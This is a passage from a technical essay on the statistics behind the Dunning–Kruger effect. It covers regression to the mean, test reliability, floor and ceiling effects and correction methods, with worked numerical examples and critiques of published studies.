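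Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, criticizes the researchers for sorting detailed ratings into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. This is a fair criticism of their most quoted result, that only about 5% of people are "unskilled and unaware of it", meaning they overestimated their score by more than 30 points. It doesn't affect the averages by rank, which use the full ratings.

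Sorting people into categories can also hide the pattern. Gaze reports that 16.5% of the bottom quarter significantly overestimated themselves, 3.9% significantly underestimated themselves, and nearly 80% were fairly accurate. He stresses the last figure, but overestimators outnumber underestimators by about four to one, so the group still leans toward overestimation. Bad luck on the test and a mild pull toward the average could explain that without any special lack of insight.

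The professors' errors clustered more tightly around zero than the beginners' errors did, which a plot of averages would not show. This looks like a difference in insight, and Nuhfer and colleagues conclude that experts are better at judging themselves. But part of the difference may exist only because professors scored so high that they had little room to overestimate.

In the newest study in this series, *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) used random numbers to simulate people who don't care about the science test and choose answers at random. They compared 11,229 real responses with the same number of simulated ones and concluded that such people could account for nearly all of the gross overestimators. Some participants in a low-stakes study probably do behave like this, so the simulation represents something that could have happened. It doesn't show that the overestimators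 were guessing, since a person with firm but mistaken ideas about science could get the same low score and feel just as confident. Response times would help to distinguish guessers from people with mistaken ideas.

### Simulated people who know their own skill

We can also assume the opposite, that everyone has perfect self-knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people each try to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. They know that nobody can do better than chance, so each expects to get 10 right. If we divide them into quartiles by result, the bottom quartile averages about 7 and the top quartile about 13. On the plot, the bottom quartile overestimates itself by about 3 and the top quartile underestimates itself by about 3. Yet nobody was wrong about their ability, and over the next 20 tosses both groups would average about 10.

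The coin guessers' estimates are unrelated to their scores, as are those of Fix's participants. But the coin guessers know their skill exactly, while Fix's participants know nothing about theirs if their test was reliable. The two groups differ in the reliability of their tests, which the plot doesn't show.

Greenberg and Cobeta ran simulations that changed one factor at a time. They began with 1,000 people whose skill averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a perfect test, and self-estimates with a small random error. No Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, even when they made the error six times as large. A small pattern appeared when they made the test too narrow to separate the very best people from the good, or the very worst from the bad. It also appeared when they removed those limits and added luck to the scores of people who knew their own skill perfectly, and it grew as they added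 more luck. They call both patterns "fake" effects.

Next they moved everyone's estimate part of the way toward the average. They call the resulting pattern "real" because these people do misjudge their own skill, even if their guesses are sensible, like those of the beginner at darts. Finally, they raised everyone's estimate.

Each of these populations can serve as a null hypothesis, the assumption that a researcher tries to reject, but they answer different questions.

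| Question | Population to compare with real people |
|---|---|
| Do people know anything about how well they did? | Everyone guesses at random |
| Do low scorers overestimate their skill, or have they just been unlucky? | Everyone knows their own skill, and the test is as noisy as the real one |
| Do unskilled people have less insight than skilled people? | Everyone follows the same rule, with realistic noise and optimism |

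Arguments about the dual-burden account concern whether low scorers have less insight into their own performance than high scorers do. Random guessing is an extreme case of everyone estimating by the same rule, because every guess ignores the guesser's performance. Simulating it is enough to show that the pattern can occur without a difference in insight. To find out whether real low scorers have less insight, however, we need a comparison population whose members know about as much about their own performance as real people do.

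### Two assumptions and an intelligence test

Greenberg and Cobeta tried to build such a population for the 1,817 Americans in their intelligence study. They converted each person's guessed percentile into an IQ score and fitted a trend line to the guesses. Their simulation with the strongest pull toward the average produced a line parallel to the real one but lower. When they added 6 IQ points to every simulated estimate, which puts the average guess at about the 65th percentile, the two lines nearly coincided.

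This fit shows that noise plus bias is sufficient to explain the average guesses, but not that it is the correct explanation. The pull toward the average sets the line's slope and the optimism sets its height, so by adjusting both we can match almost any straight line, including one from a population in which unskilled people really do have less insight. A harder test would be to predict something not used in the fitting, such as how widely the guesses scatter at each level of skill.

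Greenberg and Cobeta warn that their IQ test is noisy, estimating that its scores correlate at 0.75 with general intelligence. They say they can't be confident how much of their result is "fake", but their figures are enough for a rough answer. With a test that noisy, the estimates of people who knew their own intelligence exactly would still rise by more than half a point for each point of score. In the real data, the guesses rose by less than a tenth of a percentile for each percentile of performance, so most of the flatness must come from the guesses rather than from noise in the test.

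It is less clear that such flat guesses are reasonable. Most adults have plenty of evidence about how clever they are, and Greenberg and Cobeta suspect that people don't adjust their guesses enough to fit it. They also mention a study in which people's ratings of their own physical attractiveness rose only slowly with other people's ratings of them, and were too high on average. The dual-burden account doesn't easily explain that result, because people don't need to be attractive to recognize attractiveness. A general habit of guessing a bit above the middle would explain both results, although Greenberg and Cobeta don't rule out Kruger and Dunning's explanation for skills.

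### The dispute over whether the effect is "real"

An exchange in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, was partly a disagreement about words. In February 2022, McIntosh and Della Sala argued there that regression to the mean could explain the pattern. Dunning replied that critics who call the effect an artifact overlook that people misjudge themselves, whatever the reason. "Thus, the effect is still real", he wrote, and "the quarrel is merely over what produces it".

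McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that they had never denied the pattern. They had called it strong, but so heavily shaped by statistical artifacts that it was no real evidence for the dual-burden account. They also accused Dunning of switching definitions, and his article does switch. It first defines the effect as the idea that people without expertise can't recognize their lack of it, then ends by treating the effect as the pattern of mistaken self-estimates. Both sides think the effect is real in the second sense.

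They also don't dispute that the pattern can matter in practice. Dunning cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average.

Both sides agree that the pattern shrinks but survives when researchers use one score to group people and another to calculate their gap. Dunning takes its survival as support for his view. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that any imperfect correlation between skill and self-estimates would still produce some of the pattern. They are right that this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict it.

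The main disagreement is about how much poor insight contributes to the gap. Dunning points to two studies, each with over 3,500 people, in which the best-fitting statistical model assumed that poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that this model fitted slightly better, but note that models with and without the assumption looked the same when the researchers plotted the results by quartile. Both observations can be true if low performers have somewhat poorer insight and this adds very little to the gap. McIntosh and Della Sala expect that the worst performers will often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures, but deny that this must make them overconfident.

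They also accept one of Dunning's examples of overconfidence with a psychological cause. If £100 earns 5% compound interest for 20 years, it grows to £265. Someone who thinks the interest is a fixed £5 a year will answer £200 and feel sure of it, whereas someone with no theory is more likely to know they are guessing.

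## Checking the axes and the scale

The usual plot groups people by their scores. Grouping them by their self-estimates, or by the average of the two, can change who appears most overconfident in the same data. The scale also matters, because guesses about percentiles behave differently from guesses about points, and on any scale people can't guess below the minimum or above the maximum.

### Grouping people by their self-estimates

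In the worked example, scores average 50 and self-estimates average 58. Both have a standard deviation of 10, and they correlate at 0.4. When we group people by score, those in the bottom quartile overestimate themselves by 15.6 points on average, and those in the top quartile by 0.4.

Now suppose we group the same people by self-estimate. The quartile with the lowest guesses expects 45.3 points on average and gets 44.9. The quartile with the highest guesses expects 70.7 and gets 55.1, so the overestimate, 15.6 points here, is now at the top of the plot instead of the bottom.

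| Average gap when we group people by | Bottom quartile | Second quartile | Third quartile | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +15.6 | +9.9 | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Self-estimate | +0.4 | +6.1 | +9.9 | +15.6 |
| Average of score and self-estimate | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Skill | +13.7 | +9.5 | +6.5 | +2.3 |

Regression to the mean works in both directions, as Galton found with parents and children. The slope of the gap between self-estimate and score (E − P) is Cov(E, P)/Var(P) − 1 when scores are on the horizontal axis, and 1 − Cov(E, P)/Var(E) when self-estimates are. If the two variables have the same spread and correlate imperfectly, the first slope is negative and the second is positive.

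We can fill in the last row of the table only because we invented these people and know their skill. The less skilled among them really overestimate themselves more, because we made their guesses regressive. The usual plot comes closest to showing this, although luck makes the tilt look somewhat steeper than it is.

Grouping by self-estimate is still valid, but it answers a different question from grouping by performance. A teacher who wants to know how weak students see themselves needs groups based on performance. An employer who has only the applicants' own ratings wants to know how well people who rate themselves highly actually perform. In the example, people who expect 70 points get 54.8 on average, so the employer should take about 15 points off a self-estimate of 70, but shouldn't conclude that skilled people are the most overconfident.

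In real data, the slope doesn't always reverse when the gap (predicted minus actual grade) is plotted against predictions instead of grades. Feld and colleagues analyzed Maastricht economics students whose predictions varied much less than their grades. The gap fell as grades rose, and from the same figures we can calculate that it also fell by about 0.26 points for each extra point of predicted grade. The sample is too small to distinguish that second slope from zero, but there is no sign of a reversal.

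### Plotting the gap against the average

The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman dealt with a similar problem in medicine, where researchers often compare two ways of measuring the same thing, such as two blood pressure monitors. If they plot the difference between the readings against one monitor's readings, that monitor's errors enter both axes and tilt the plot. Bland and Altman recommended plotting the difference against the average of the two readings.

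The algebra shows why this seems fair to both variables:

Cov(E − P, (E + P)/2) = ½ [Var(E) + Cov(E, P) − Cov(E, P) − Var(P)] = ½ [Var(E) − Var(P)]

The two covariances between estimates and scores cancel, leaving half the difference between the variances. In the worked example the variances are equal, so the gap is 8 points everywhere, and it would stay that way if we changed the correlation to 0.1 or 0.9 without changing the variances. The tilt therefore shows which variable is more spread out, but it doesn't measure how well people know themselves.

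With two blood pressure monitors, that can be useful. If both contain about the same amount of random error and one gives more spread-out readings, it probably exaggerates the differences between patients. A self-estimate and a test score are not two instruments of the same kind, and there is no reason to expect equal noise in them. Under the model from the second section,

Var(E) − Var(P) = (b² − 1) Var(T) + Var(v) − Var(u)

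where b is the number of points by which estimates rise for each point of skill, v is scatter in the estimates and u is luck in the score. For the worked example the right-hand side is −60 + 80 − 20, which comes to zero. The scatter in people's guesses happens to hide the fact that the guesses are regressive, and the flat line conceals a real difference between low and high skill.

The plot can also tilt when there is no real effect. In the first stage of the example, everyone knows their own skill exactly. Scores are more spread out than estimates because they contain luck, so the plot has end gaps of +1.4 and −1.4. In the second stage, the estimates scatter around each person's skill and are noisier than the scores, so the end gaps are −3.7 at the bottom and +3.7 at the top. We would conclude that the best people are overconfident and the worst are underconfident, although the average estimate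 is exactly right at every level of skill.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data

Psychologists who study probability judgments ran into this problem before the Dunning–Kruger effect had a name. One group took events whose probability they knew and averaged people's estimates for them. The averages were too close to the middle of the scale, which suggested that people were underconfident. Another group sorted people's answers by how sure they were and counted how many were right. Of the answers people were 90% sure of, for instance, fewer than 90% were right, which suggested overconfidence.

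Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people form a true judgment and random error alters it before they report it.

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 70% on 100 days and 30% on another 100. A forecaster always knows which kind of day it is, but on a quarter of the days of each kind she announces the other number by mistake. Her forecasts for the 70% days average only 60%, so she seems too cautious. If we group the days by her forecast instead, the 100 days on which she announces 70% include 75 with a 70% chance of rain and 25 with a 30% chance. We would expect rain on about 60 of them, so she seems too confident, even though she knew the correct chance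 every day.

Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The forecaster is a fair example. Someone who plans picnics by her announcements will get wet more often than expected, so her statements are overconfident in a practical sense. But no bias in her thinking caused this, so a psychologist would be wrong to propose one.

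### A claim that the effect runs the other way

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, the economists Dawson and de Meza (2026) use a reversed analysis to argue that Kruger and Dunning had things backwards. They propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability, much like the peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry it. Strong self-belief leads people into bad decisions, but it harms able people less. A novice who thinks he is a brilliant driver will probably crash, but a near-expert probably won't. Able people also gain more from being taken seriously, since they can use the opportunities it brings. Everyone is then under pressure to believe a little more in themselves, so people's self-beliefs become inflated but still indicate who is able.

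The theory also covers loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than is sensible. Loss aversion makes overconfident people act more cautiously, which reduces the harm their beliefs do them. People mostly hide this caution, so it doesn't interfere with the signal.

The theory implies that abler people should be more overconfident, which is the opposite of what the usual plot shows. In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, Dawson and de Meza describe reanalysing one of the largest modern replications of the 1999 experiments, with several thousand participants. The description fits the data that Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths collected for *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021), with about 4,000 people in each of two studies. Dawson and de Meza extended the idea of grouping people by their expected scores, so as to treat randomness in scores and in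 predictions "equally". People with high expectations did better on the test and were also more overconfident. In a University of Bath press release, Dawson said of overconfidence that "it is the most capable among us who exhibit it the most".

They are right that bad luck inflates low scorers' gaps in the usual plot. But removing luck can only raise the slope of the gap from b × reliability − 1 to b − 1, where b is the number of points self-estimates rise for each point of skill. Abler people are more overconfident only if b is greater than 1. Since the slope of estimates on scores is b times reliability, that slope would have to be greater than the reliability of the test. If estimates rise by 0.4 points per point of score, for example, the reversal is real only if reliability is below 0.4.

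Noisier estimates can produce the reversal without any such relationship. In the second stage of the worked example, people's skill and overconfidence are unrelated. But when we group these people by self-estimate, those in the quartile with the highest guesses score 58 and overestimate themselves by 8 points, while those in the quartile with the lowest guesses score 42 and underestimate themselves by 8. So people with high expectations perform better and look more overconfident, which is the combination Dawson and de Meza report.

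A method that treats the two variables alike is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem. If estimates and scores have equal spread, as in the finished example, we could swap the two columns of data without changing the overall picture, apart from the 8 points of optimism. Such a method will therefore show no tilt in either direction. If the estimates are more spread out than the scores, the usual methods of this kind, including Bland and Altman's plot and fitting the line that minimizes the perpendicular distances to the points, show a tilt toward overconfidence at the top.

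Plotting against the average can even reverse the direction of the effect. Let us keep b at 0.5, so that less skilled people really do overestimate themselves more, and raise the standard deviation of the scatter in the guesses from 9 points to 11. The plot then shows gaps of +5.2 at the bottom end and +10.8 at the top. If we could group people by skill, the gaps would be +13.7 at the bottom and +2.3 at the top.

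The noise in self-estimates is also easy to underestimate, because much of it is stable rather than momentary. Some people are consistently more confident than others of the same ability, and would guess high again next week. In the science-literacy study by Nuhfer and his colleagues, self-ratings and scores would have correlated at only about 0.68 even without measurement error, so more than half of the variance in the ratings was unrelated to skill. Correcting both variables for unreliability would not remove these stable differences in confidence, which could still bias the result toward overconfidence at the top.

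The finding that confident people do better supports the signaling part of the theory, since a listener hears a person's confidence and has to guess their ability. Supporting the claim that more able people are more overconfident requires a measure of ability unaffected by luck or self-belief. Without one, the reversed result is no better evidence about skill than the usual plot, and it may be worse.

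### Points and percentiles

Kruger and Dunning's most quoted results are in percentiles, and converting points into percentiles can itself create a difference between the errors of low and high scorers. On a normally distributed test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 37 is at about the 10th percentile and a score of 63 is at about the 90th. Suppose two people with these scores both guess 8 points too high and both know how the class did as a whole. The low scorer expects 45 points, which would be the 31st percentile, and the high scorer expects 71, which would be the 98th. The same error in points becomes an overestimate of 21 percentile points for the low scorer and 8 for the high scorer, because scores are crowded together in the middle and sparse at the ends.

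Percentiles also fix the spread of one variable in advance. People's actual percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation is always about 29, however similar the people are. Guesses tend to bunch somewhere above the middle. If the guesses have a standard deviation of 20, a plot of the gap against the average must slope downward. It can slope upward only if guesses crowd toward both ends of the scale. Guesses in points have no such constraint, so the same group might show the Dunning–Kruger pattern in percentiles and the reverse in points, even in a plot designed to favor neither variable.

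People also need different knowledge to estimate themselves on each scale. Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The trouble with overconfidence* that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but mistakenly think they did worse than others. A researcher who reports that people were "overconfident" needs to say on which scale.

### Floors and ceilings

Random errors don't cancel out near the ends of a scale, and the effect can be large. Suppose a student will score 95 out of 100, and her guesses would scatter around 95 with a standard deviation of 15 if the scale had no upper limit. If she reports 100 whenever her impression is higher than that, her guesses average about 91. Guesses with the same scatter from a student who will score 40 rarely reach either end, so they average 40.

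Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles are an extreme case. The bottom quartile solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10, so its members could underestimate themselves by at most 0.3 puzzles on average, and any larger average error had to be upward. They guessed an average of 5.5, close to the 5 we would expect if they had picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. The guesses show that these students had little idea how they had done, but not that they were biased toward thinking well of themselves.

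On a percentile scale, many people in every study are close to the minimum or maximum. People in the bottom quartile average the 12.5th percentile, so on average they can underestimate themselves by at most 12.5 points but overestimate themselves by as much as 87.5. The economists Krajc and Ortmann noted that students in the bottom quartile who misjudge their quartile can only guess too high, and those in the top quartile can only guess too low.

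The limits are tighter still on questions with two possible answers, a common format in research on confidence. People choose an answer and say how sure they are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Someone who gets half the questions right can't be underconfident, because the scale starts at 50%, and someone who gets them all right can't be overconfident. If people spread their ratings evenly over the scale whatever they knew, their average confidence would be 75%, so they would be overconfident when they got fewer than 75% right and underconfident when they got more.

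Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that small errors in how people use the scale are enough to produce part of this pattern, because errors near the ends can go in only one direction. They fitted a random-error model to almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory, and it reproduced the relationship between confidence and accuracy almost exactly. They also reviewed earlier studies of general knowledge and found that the tendency toward overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones nearly disappeared once they allowed for the ends of the scale and for shared error.

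### Can the ends of the scale explain the whole pattern?

Magnus and Peresetsky studied 665 second-year students at an economics college in Moscow who took a statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. The exam had two parts worth 50 points each. After the first part, and before seeing the second, students could predict their total score out of 100. Anyone who came within 3 points earned a bonus point, and 97% of the students made a prediction.

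The bonus also distorted some predictions. Students sat three such exams a year and needed at least 25 points on the third to pass the course. Many predicted between 21 and 27, so that the bonus would turn a grade of 24 into a pass. Magnus and Peresetsky therefore used only the second exam of each year.

These students predicted an average grade of 38.6 and earned an average of 39.8, so they showed no general optimism. They overestimated themselves by 5.2 points in 2017, when grades were unusually low, and underestimated themselves by about 3 or 4 points in each of the other years. Magnus and Peresetsky shifted each year's predictions to make their average equal that year's average grade.

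They built their model in three steps. In the first, a student's prediction is her grade plus random noise:

prediction = grade + noise

The noise averages zero and has the same spread for everybody. Predictions then rise by exactly one point for each point of grade, and the average gap between prediction and grade is zero at every grade.

In the second step, a student whose noisy impression falls below 0 predicts 0, and one whose impression goes above 100 predicts 100. Economists call this a tobit model. The best estimate of the noise's standard deviation was 12.5 points. With noise of that size, the limits hardly matter in the middle of the scale. Even a student with a grade of 20 would overestimate herself by only about 0.3 points on average.

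The third step accounts for the fact that no student predicts 0 or 100. A student whose impression falls below 0 now picks a number some random distance above 0, and one whose impression goes above 100 picks a number some random distance below 100. Magnus and Peresetsky derive the average prediction at each grade from the chance that the impression lands below, on or above the scale and the average prediction in each case.

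They first estimated this version by maximum likelihood, which finds the noise that makes the individual predictions most probable. The noise had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, and the curve matched the real average predictions well at low grades but not at high ones. They then chose the values that brought the curve as close as possible to the average predictions. That curve fitted almost perfectly, but the standard deviation of the noise was 29.6 points.

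From their formula we can calculate what each version implies:

| Grade | Average prediction if the noise is 12.7 | Average prediction if the noise is 29.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 57 |
| 80 | 78 | 69 |

The real differences between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of 13.0, so the first column is the realistic one. If the noise had a standard deviation of 29.6, a student with a grade of 40 would miss by more than 30 points about 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for a standard deviation of 13. The near-perfect curve therefore depends on predictions being much more scattered than they were. With realistic noise, the ends of the scale account for about 2 of the 11 points by which the well-fitting curve falls short at a grade of 80. Only 14% of the grades were above 60, so the data provide little evidence about the high end anyway.

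Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation and "does not reflect human nature". Even a good fit with realistic noise would not have justified that conclusion, because the first step of their model assumes away the main alternatives. It fixes the slope at one point of prediction per point of grade, which excludes regressive estimates. It also leaves out luck, although the students made their predictions before seeing half the exam, and those who then did badly on the second part would have ended up with low grades and high predictions. A fairer test would be to let the slope vary and see whether the limits still improved the fit.

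The effect of the scale's limits is also compatible with the dual-burden account. Suppose weaker students judge themselves less accurately, so that the noise in their predictions has a standard deviation of 25 points instead of 12.5. This would leave their average prediction unchanged in the middle of the scale, but at a grade of 20, with fixed limits, it would raise the average overestimate from 0.3 points to 3. Poorer insight can therefore produce overestimation near the floor even if weak students don't tend to flatter themselves. The reluctance to predict 0 or 100, which the third step adds, is also a fact about how people guess.

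Magnus and Peresetsky suggest that limits might even explain why tall parents have shorter children, if babies who inherit an extreme height are less likely to survive until birth. They mention 130 and 230 centimeters as possible soft limits. But Galton's couples who averaged three inches above the norm were at about 181 centimeters on his adjusted scale, far from either limit, and their children still regressed a third of the way to the mean.

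To apply the same reasoning to self-estimates, researchers can redraw the line using only people whose scores are at least two standard deviations of the prediction error from both ends of the scale. For the Moscow exam, that means grades from 26 to 74. If the line still rises by less than one point for each point along the horizontal axis, the ends of the scale are not the main reason for its shallow slope.

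## Removing luck from the performance score

The usual plot uses the same test score twice, once to group people and once to calculate the gap between their score and their self-estimate, so luck in that score affects both. This happens even in the middle of the scale, where the scale's limits hardly matter. Researchers can correct for this shared error by adjusting the slope of the line for the test's reliability, grouping people by their results on a second test, or using the second test as an instrumental variable, a technique from economics. All three methods leave regressive self-estimates in place, so any gap that remains is not yet evidence of poor insight.

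### Correcting for reliability

In the model from the second section, self-estimates rise by b points for each extra point of skill, but only by b × reliability for each extra point of score. A researcher who knows the reliability can work backwards:

1. Fit a straight line to self-estimates plotted against scores.
2. Divide its slope by the reliability, which gives b.
3. Subtract 1, which gives the slope of the gap against skill.

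In the worked example, the reliability is 0.8, and estimates rise by 0.4 points for each point of score. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives a b of 0.5, so the gap falls by 0.5 for each extra point of skill. Before the correction, it seemed to fall by 0.6.

The subtraction has to come last, because dividing the slope of the gap, −0.6, by 0.8 gives −0.75, which makes the pattern look steeper when the correction should make it flatter.

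The corrected line passes through the same averages as the old one (50 for scores and 58 for estimates), but its horizontal axis now represents skill. We therefore can't find the bottom quartile's gap by reading the line at 37.3, the quartile's average score. Its members were unlucky on the whole, so their average skill is higher. A formula from the psychologist Truman Kelley, which Brennan and Lee (2022) use in a report on pass–fail decisions, gives the expected skill of people with a particular score:

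expected skill = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

For the bottom quartile this comes to 39.8. The average estimate at that level of skill is 52.9, so the gap is +13.1, compared with +15.6 on the usual plot. The top quartile's gap grows from +0.4 to +2.9.

The method assumes that people's estimates don't reflect their luck on the test, which is doubtful when they guess their score afterwards. The result also depends heavily on the reliability figure used. With an observed slope of 0.4, b would be 0.44 if reliability were 0.9, and 0.67 if it were 0.6.

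### Estimating reliability from published figures

Many papers report the average and standard deviation of the scores but not the reliability. If the test marks each question simply right or wrong, we can estimate reliability with KR-21, one of a set of formulas that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937:

reliability ≈ k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M) / (k × variance)]

Here k is the number of questions, M is the average score, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Statistics How To's *Kuder-Richardson Formula 20 (KR-20)* gives the same formula but mistakenly calls the number of questions the sample size. Using the number of test-takers for k would make the result badly wrong in a large study.

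Jansen and colleagues gave 3,515 people a 20-question grammar test based on Kruger and Dunning's. The average score was 10.17 and the standard deviation 3.40, so the variance was 11.56. If everyone had the same 51% chance of getting each question right, scores would differ only by luck, and their variance would be M(k − M)/k, or 5.0, where M is the average score and k the number of questions. That is 43% of the actual variance, which leaves 57% for skill. Multiplying this share by k/(k − 1), here 20/19, gives a reliability of about 0.60. The adjustment is upward because people do differ in skill, and luck adds less variance to the scores of those whose chance of a right answer is far from 50%.

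Someone who scored 4 on this test therefore has an expected skill of about 6.5:

0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × 10.17 = 6.5

If everyone who scored 4 estimated their own skill exactly, they would still seem to overestimate themselves by 2.5 points. Each question had five options, so someone who guessed every answer would score 4 on average. Presumably some people who scored 4 knew nothing, and others knew a little but were unlucky in their guesses.

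KR-21 assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes KR-21 too low. The University of Florida's *Module 4 Resource Formulae for Reliability Studies* calls it easier to use but less accurate than KR-20, which needs the proportion of people who got each question right. If the proportions for the grammar questions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, KR-20 would be 0.64, and the expected skill of a person who scored 4 would fall to 6.2.

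In a separate technical report, Brennan and Lee (2022) explain that the difference arises because KR-21 includes "absolute" error. Suppose a test happens to contain many hard questions, which lowers everyone's score without changing anyone's position in the group. KR-21 counts the drop as luck because another set of questions would have given different scores, whereas classical test theory counts only errors that change people's positions relative to one another.

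KR-21 can also err in the opposite direction. It uses the results of one sitting, so it can't account for luck that affects the whole sitting, such as a headache or a noisy room. A person's scores would vary more from day to day than the formula implies.

Kelley's formula assumes that expected skill rises in a straight line with score. Brennan (2022) argues that this assumption conflicts with other parts of classical test theory. For example, a person whose true skill is 4 would average 4 over many grammar tests, but the formula would turn those scores into an average of 6.5. The formula suits groups of people selected by their score, but is unsuited to correcting the score of someone whose skill we already know from other evidence.

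### Grouping people by a second test

Researchers can separate the two uses of the score by giving people a second test of the same skill. They group people by their scores on the second test and calculate the gap between each person's self-estimate and actual score on the first.

Suppose the people in the worked example take a second test with the same reliability. The bottom quartile on the second test averages 37.3 on it, partly through bad luck. That luck doesn't affect their scores on the first test, which average 39.8. Their estimates average 52.9, so the gap between their estimates and their first-test scores is +13.1. For the top quartile on the second test, the gap is +2.9.

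These are the same end gaps as with the reliability correction, but the slope is different. The gap falls by only 0.4 for each extra point on the second test, because scores on that test contain luck too. Being 12.7 points below average on it corresponds to being only 10.2 points below average in skill. In general,

slope of the gap on the second test = (b − 1) × reliability of the second test

Grouping people by their scores on a second test therefore makes any real relationship between skill and overconfidence look weaker than it is, and a very unreliable second test can hide it almost completely.

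A researcher with only one test can split it, for example by grouping people by their scores on the odd-numbered questions and calculating the gap from the even-numbered ones. Both half-scores are doubled to put them on the original scale. McIntosh and his colleagues in Edinburgh similarly used separate blocks of trials. Each half is less reliable than the whole test. In the worked example, the two halves would correlate at 0.67, the slope would be −0.33, and the end gaps would be +12.6 and +3.4.

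The correlation between the halves, r, also gives the reliability of the full test through the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.67, for example, gives a reliability of 0.8. Splitting a test removes only the luck that differs from question to question. A second test on another day also removes luck that lasts for the whole sitting, such as a headache that lowers the scores on both halves.

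### Using the second test as an instrument

We can allow for luck in the second test by dividing one slope by another:

slope of the gap on skill = slope of the gap on the second test / slope of the first test on the second test

In the worked example, each extra point on the second test goes with 0.4 points less overestimation and 0.8 more points on the first test. Dividing −0.4 by 0.8 gives −0.5, which equals b − 1.

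Economists call the second test an instrumental variable. They usually predict each person's score on the first test from the second, then fit a line to the gaps plotted against the predicted scores. The predictions contain none of the luck from the first test. They are also less spread out than the raw scores on the second test, which corrects for the luck in that test.

| Method | Slope of the gap | Bottom quartile's gap | Top quartile's gap |
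|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.6 | +15.6 | +0.4 |
| Correction for reliability | −0.5 | +13.1 | +2.9 |
| Grouping by a second test | −0.4 | +13.1 | +2.9 |
| Second test as an instrument | −0.5 | +13.1 | +2.9 |

With an instrument, the researcher doesn't need to know the reliability of either test. The second test can use a different scale, since any change of units cancels when we divide. But scores on the two tests must be related, and if the relationship is weak, the denominator is close to zero and the result is very imprecise. Feld and colleagues add that luck in the second test must be unrelated to people's skill, to their overconfidence and to their luck in the first test. If a headache lowered someone's scores on both tests, for example, part of the shared error would remain.

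### The 2002 exchange

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller used one test result to measure skill and another to calculate the gap between self-estimate and performance, and found no evidence of a Dunning–Kruger effect. None of the differences between people that they tested explained why low scorers misjudged themselves. High performers did worse on one measure, as they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of how others had done when they estimated their rank.

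However, the two versions of their difficult test correlated at only 0.17, so the test could have hidden almost any pattern. If people's estimates had not risen with skill at all, the true slope would have been −1, but by the formula above the measured slope would have been only −0.17. With a b of 0.5, it would have been −0.085. Failing to find a pattern under those conditions is weak evidence that there was none, as Feld and colleagues also suggest.

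Krueger and Mueller found that errors were no longer asymmetric after a correction. This finding is easier to accept, but it concerns a different question. In the worked example, removing the optimism makes the gaps at the two ends equal in size but doesn't change the slope.

In a reply in the same journal, quoted by Replication Index, Kruger and Dunning accepted that unreliable tests can contribute to the apparent errors of top and bottom performers. But they reanalyzed their original data and concluded that unreliability "cannot fully explain this miscalibration".

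We can roughly check their conclusion for the grammar study. The 1999 paper gave no standard deviation for the test, but the average score was 13.3 and the bottom quartile averaged 9.2. If the scores were close to normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 3.2, and KR-21 again gives a reliability of about 0.60. The same method gives just under 0.5 for the logic test. For luck alone to explain the results, the reliabilities would have had to be as low as 0.11 and 0.08, so Kruger and Dunning were right that something else must have contributed.

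With a reliability of 0.60, the correction is still substantial. Students in the bottom quartile in grammar scored at the 10th percentile and guessed the 61st. We would expect them to score at about the 26th percentile on an equivalent test, which reduces their overestimate from 51 points to about 35, so most of it remains. The top quartile scored at the 89th percentile and guessed the 70th. We would expect them to score at about the 73rd on an equivalent test, which reduces their underestimate from 19 points to only about 3.

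### Exams and debates

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including both Dunning and Kruger, studied the question using tests that people cared about in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. They asked 124 students on a psychology course to estimate their scores immediately after a 40-point exam. On average, the bottom quartile scored 22.2 and guessed 30.4, while the top quartile scored 34.8 and guessed 32.9.

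Five weeks later the students took a second exam, and their scores on the two exams correlated at 0.50 and their ranks at 0.52. Ehrlinger and colleagues took these correlations as the reliability of the exam and divided the slope of the estimates by them. By their calculation, the correction reduced the bottom quartile's overestimate from 8.4 points to 7.2 and the top quartile's underestimate from 1.7 to 0.2. On the percentile scale, it took only about 5 points off the bottom quartile's overestimate of 49. Replication Index quotes Dunning as later writing that correcting for unreliability had "only a negligible impact" on how much the bottom performers overestimated themselves.

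Ehrlinger and colleagues report that they divided the slope of the estimates by the reliability, so this part of their procedure was correct. Feld and colleagues mistakenly object that they divided the slope of the gap, which would only increase the bias.

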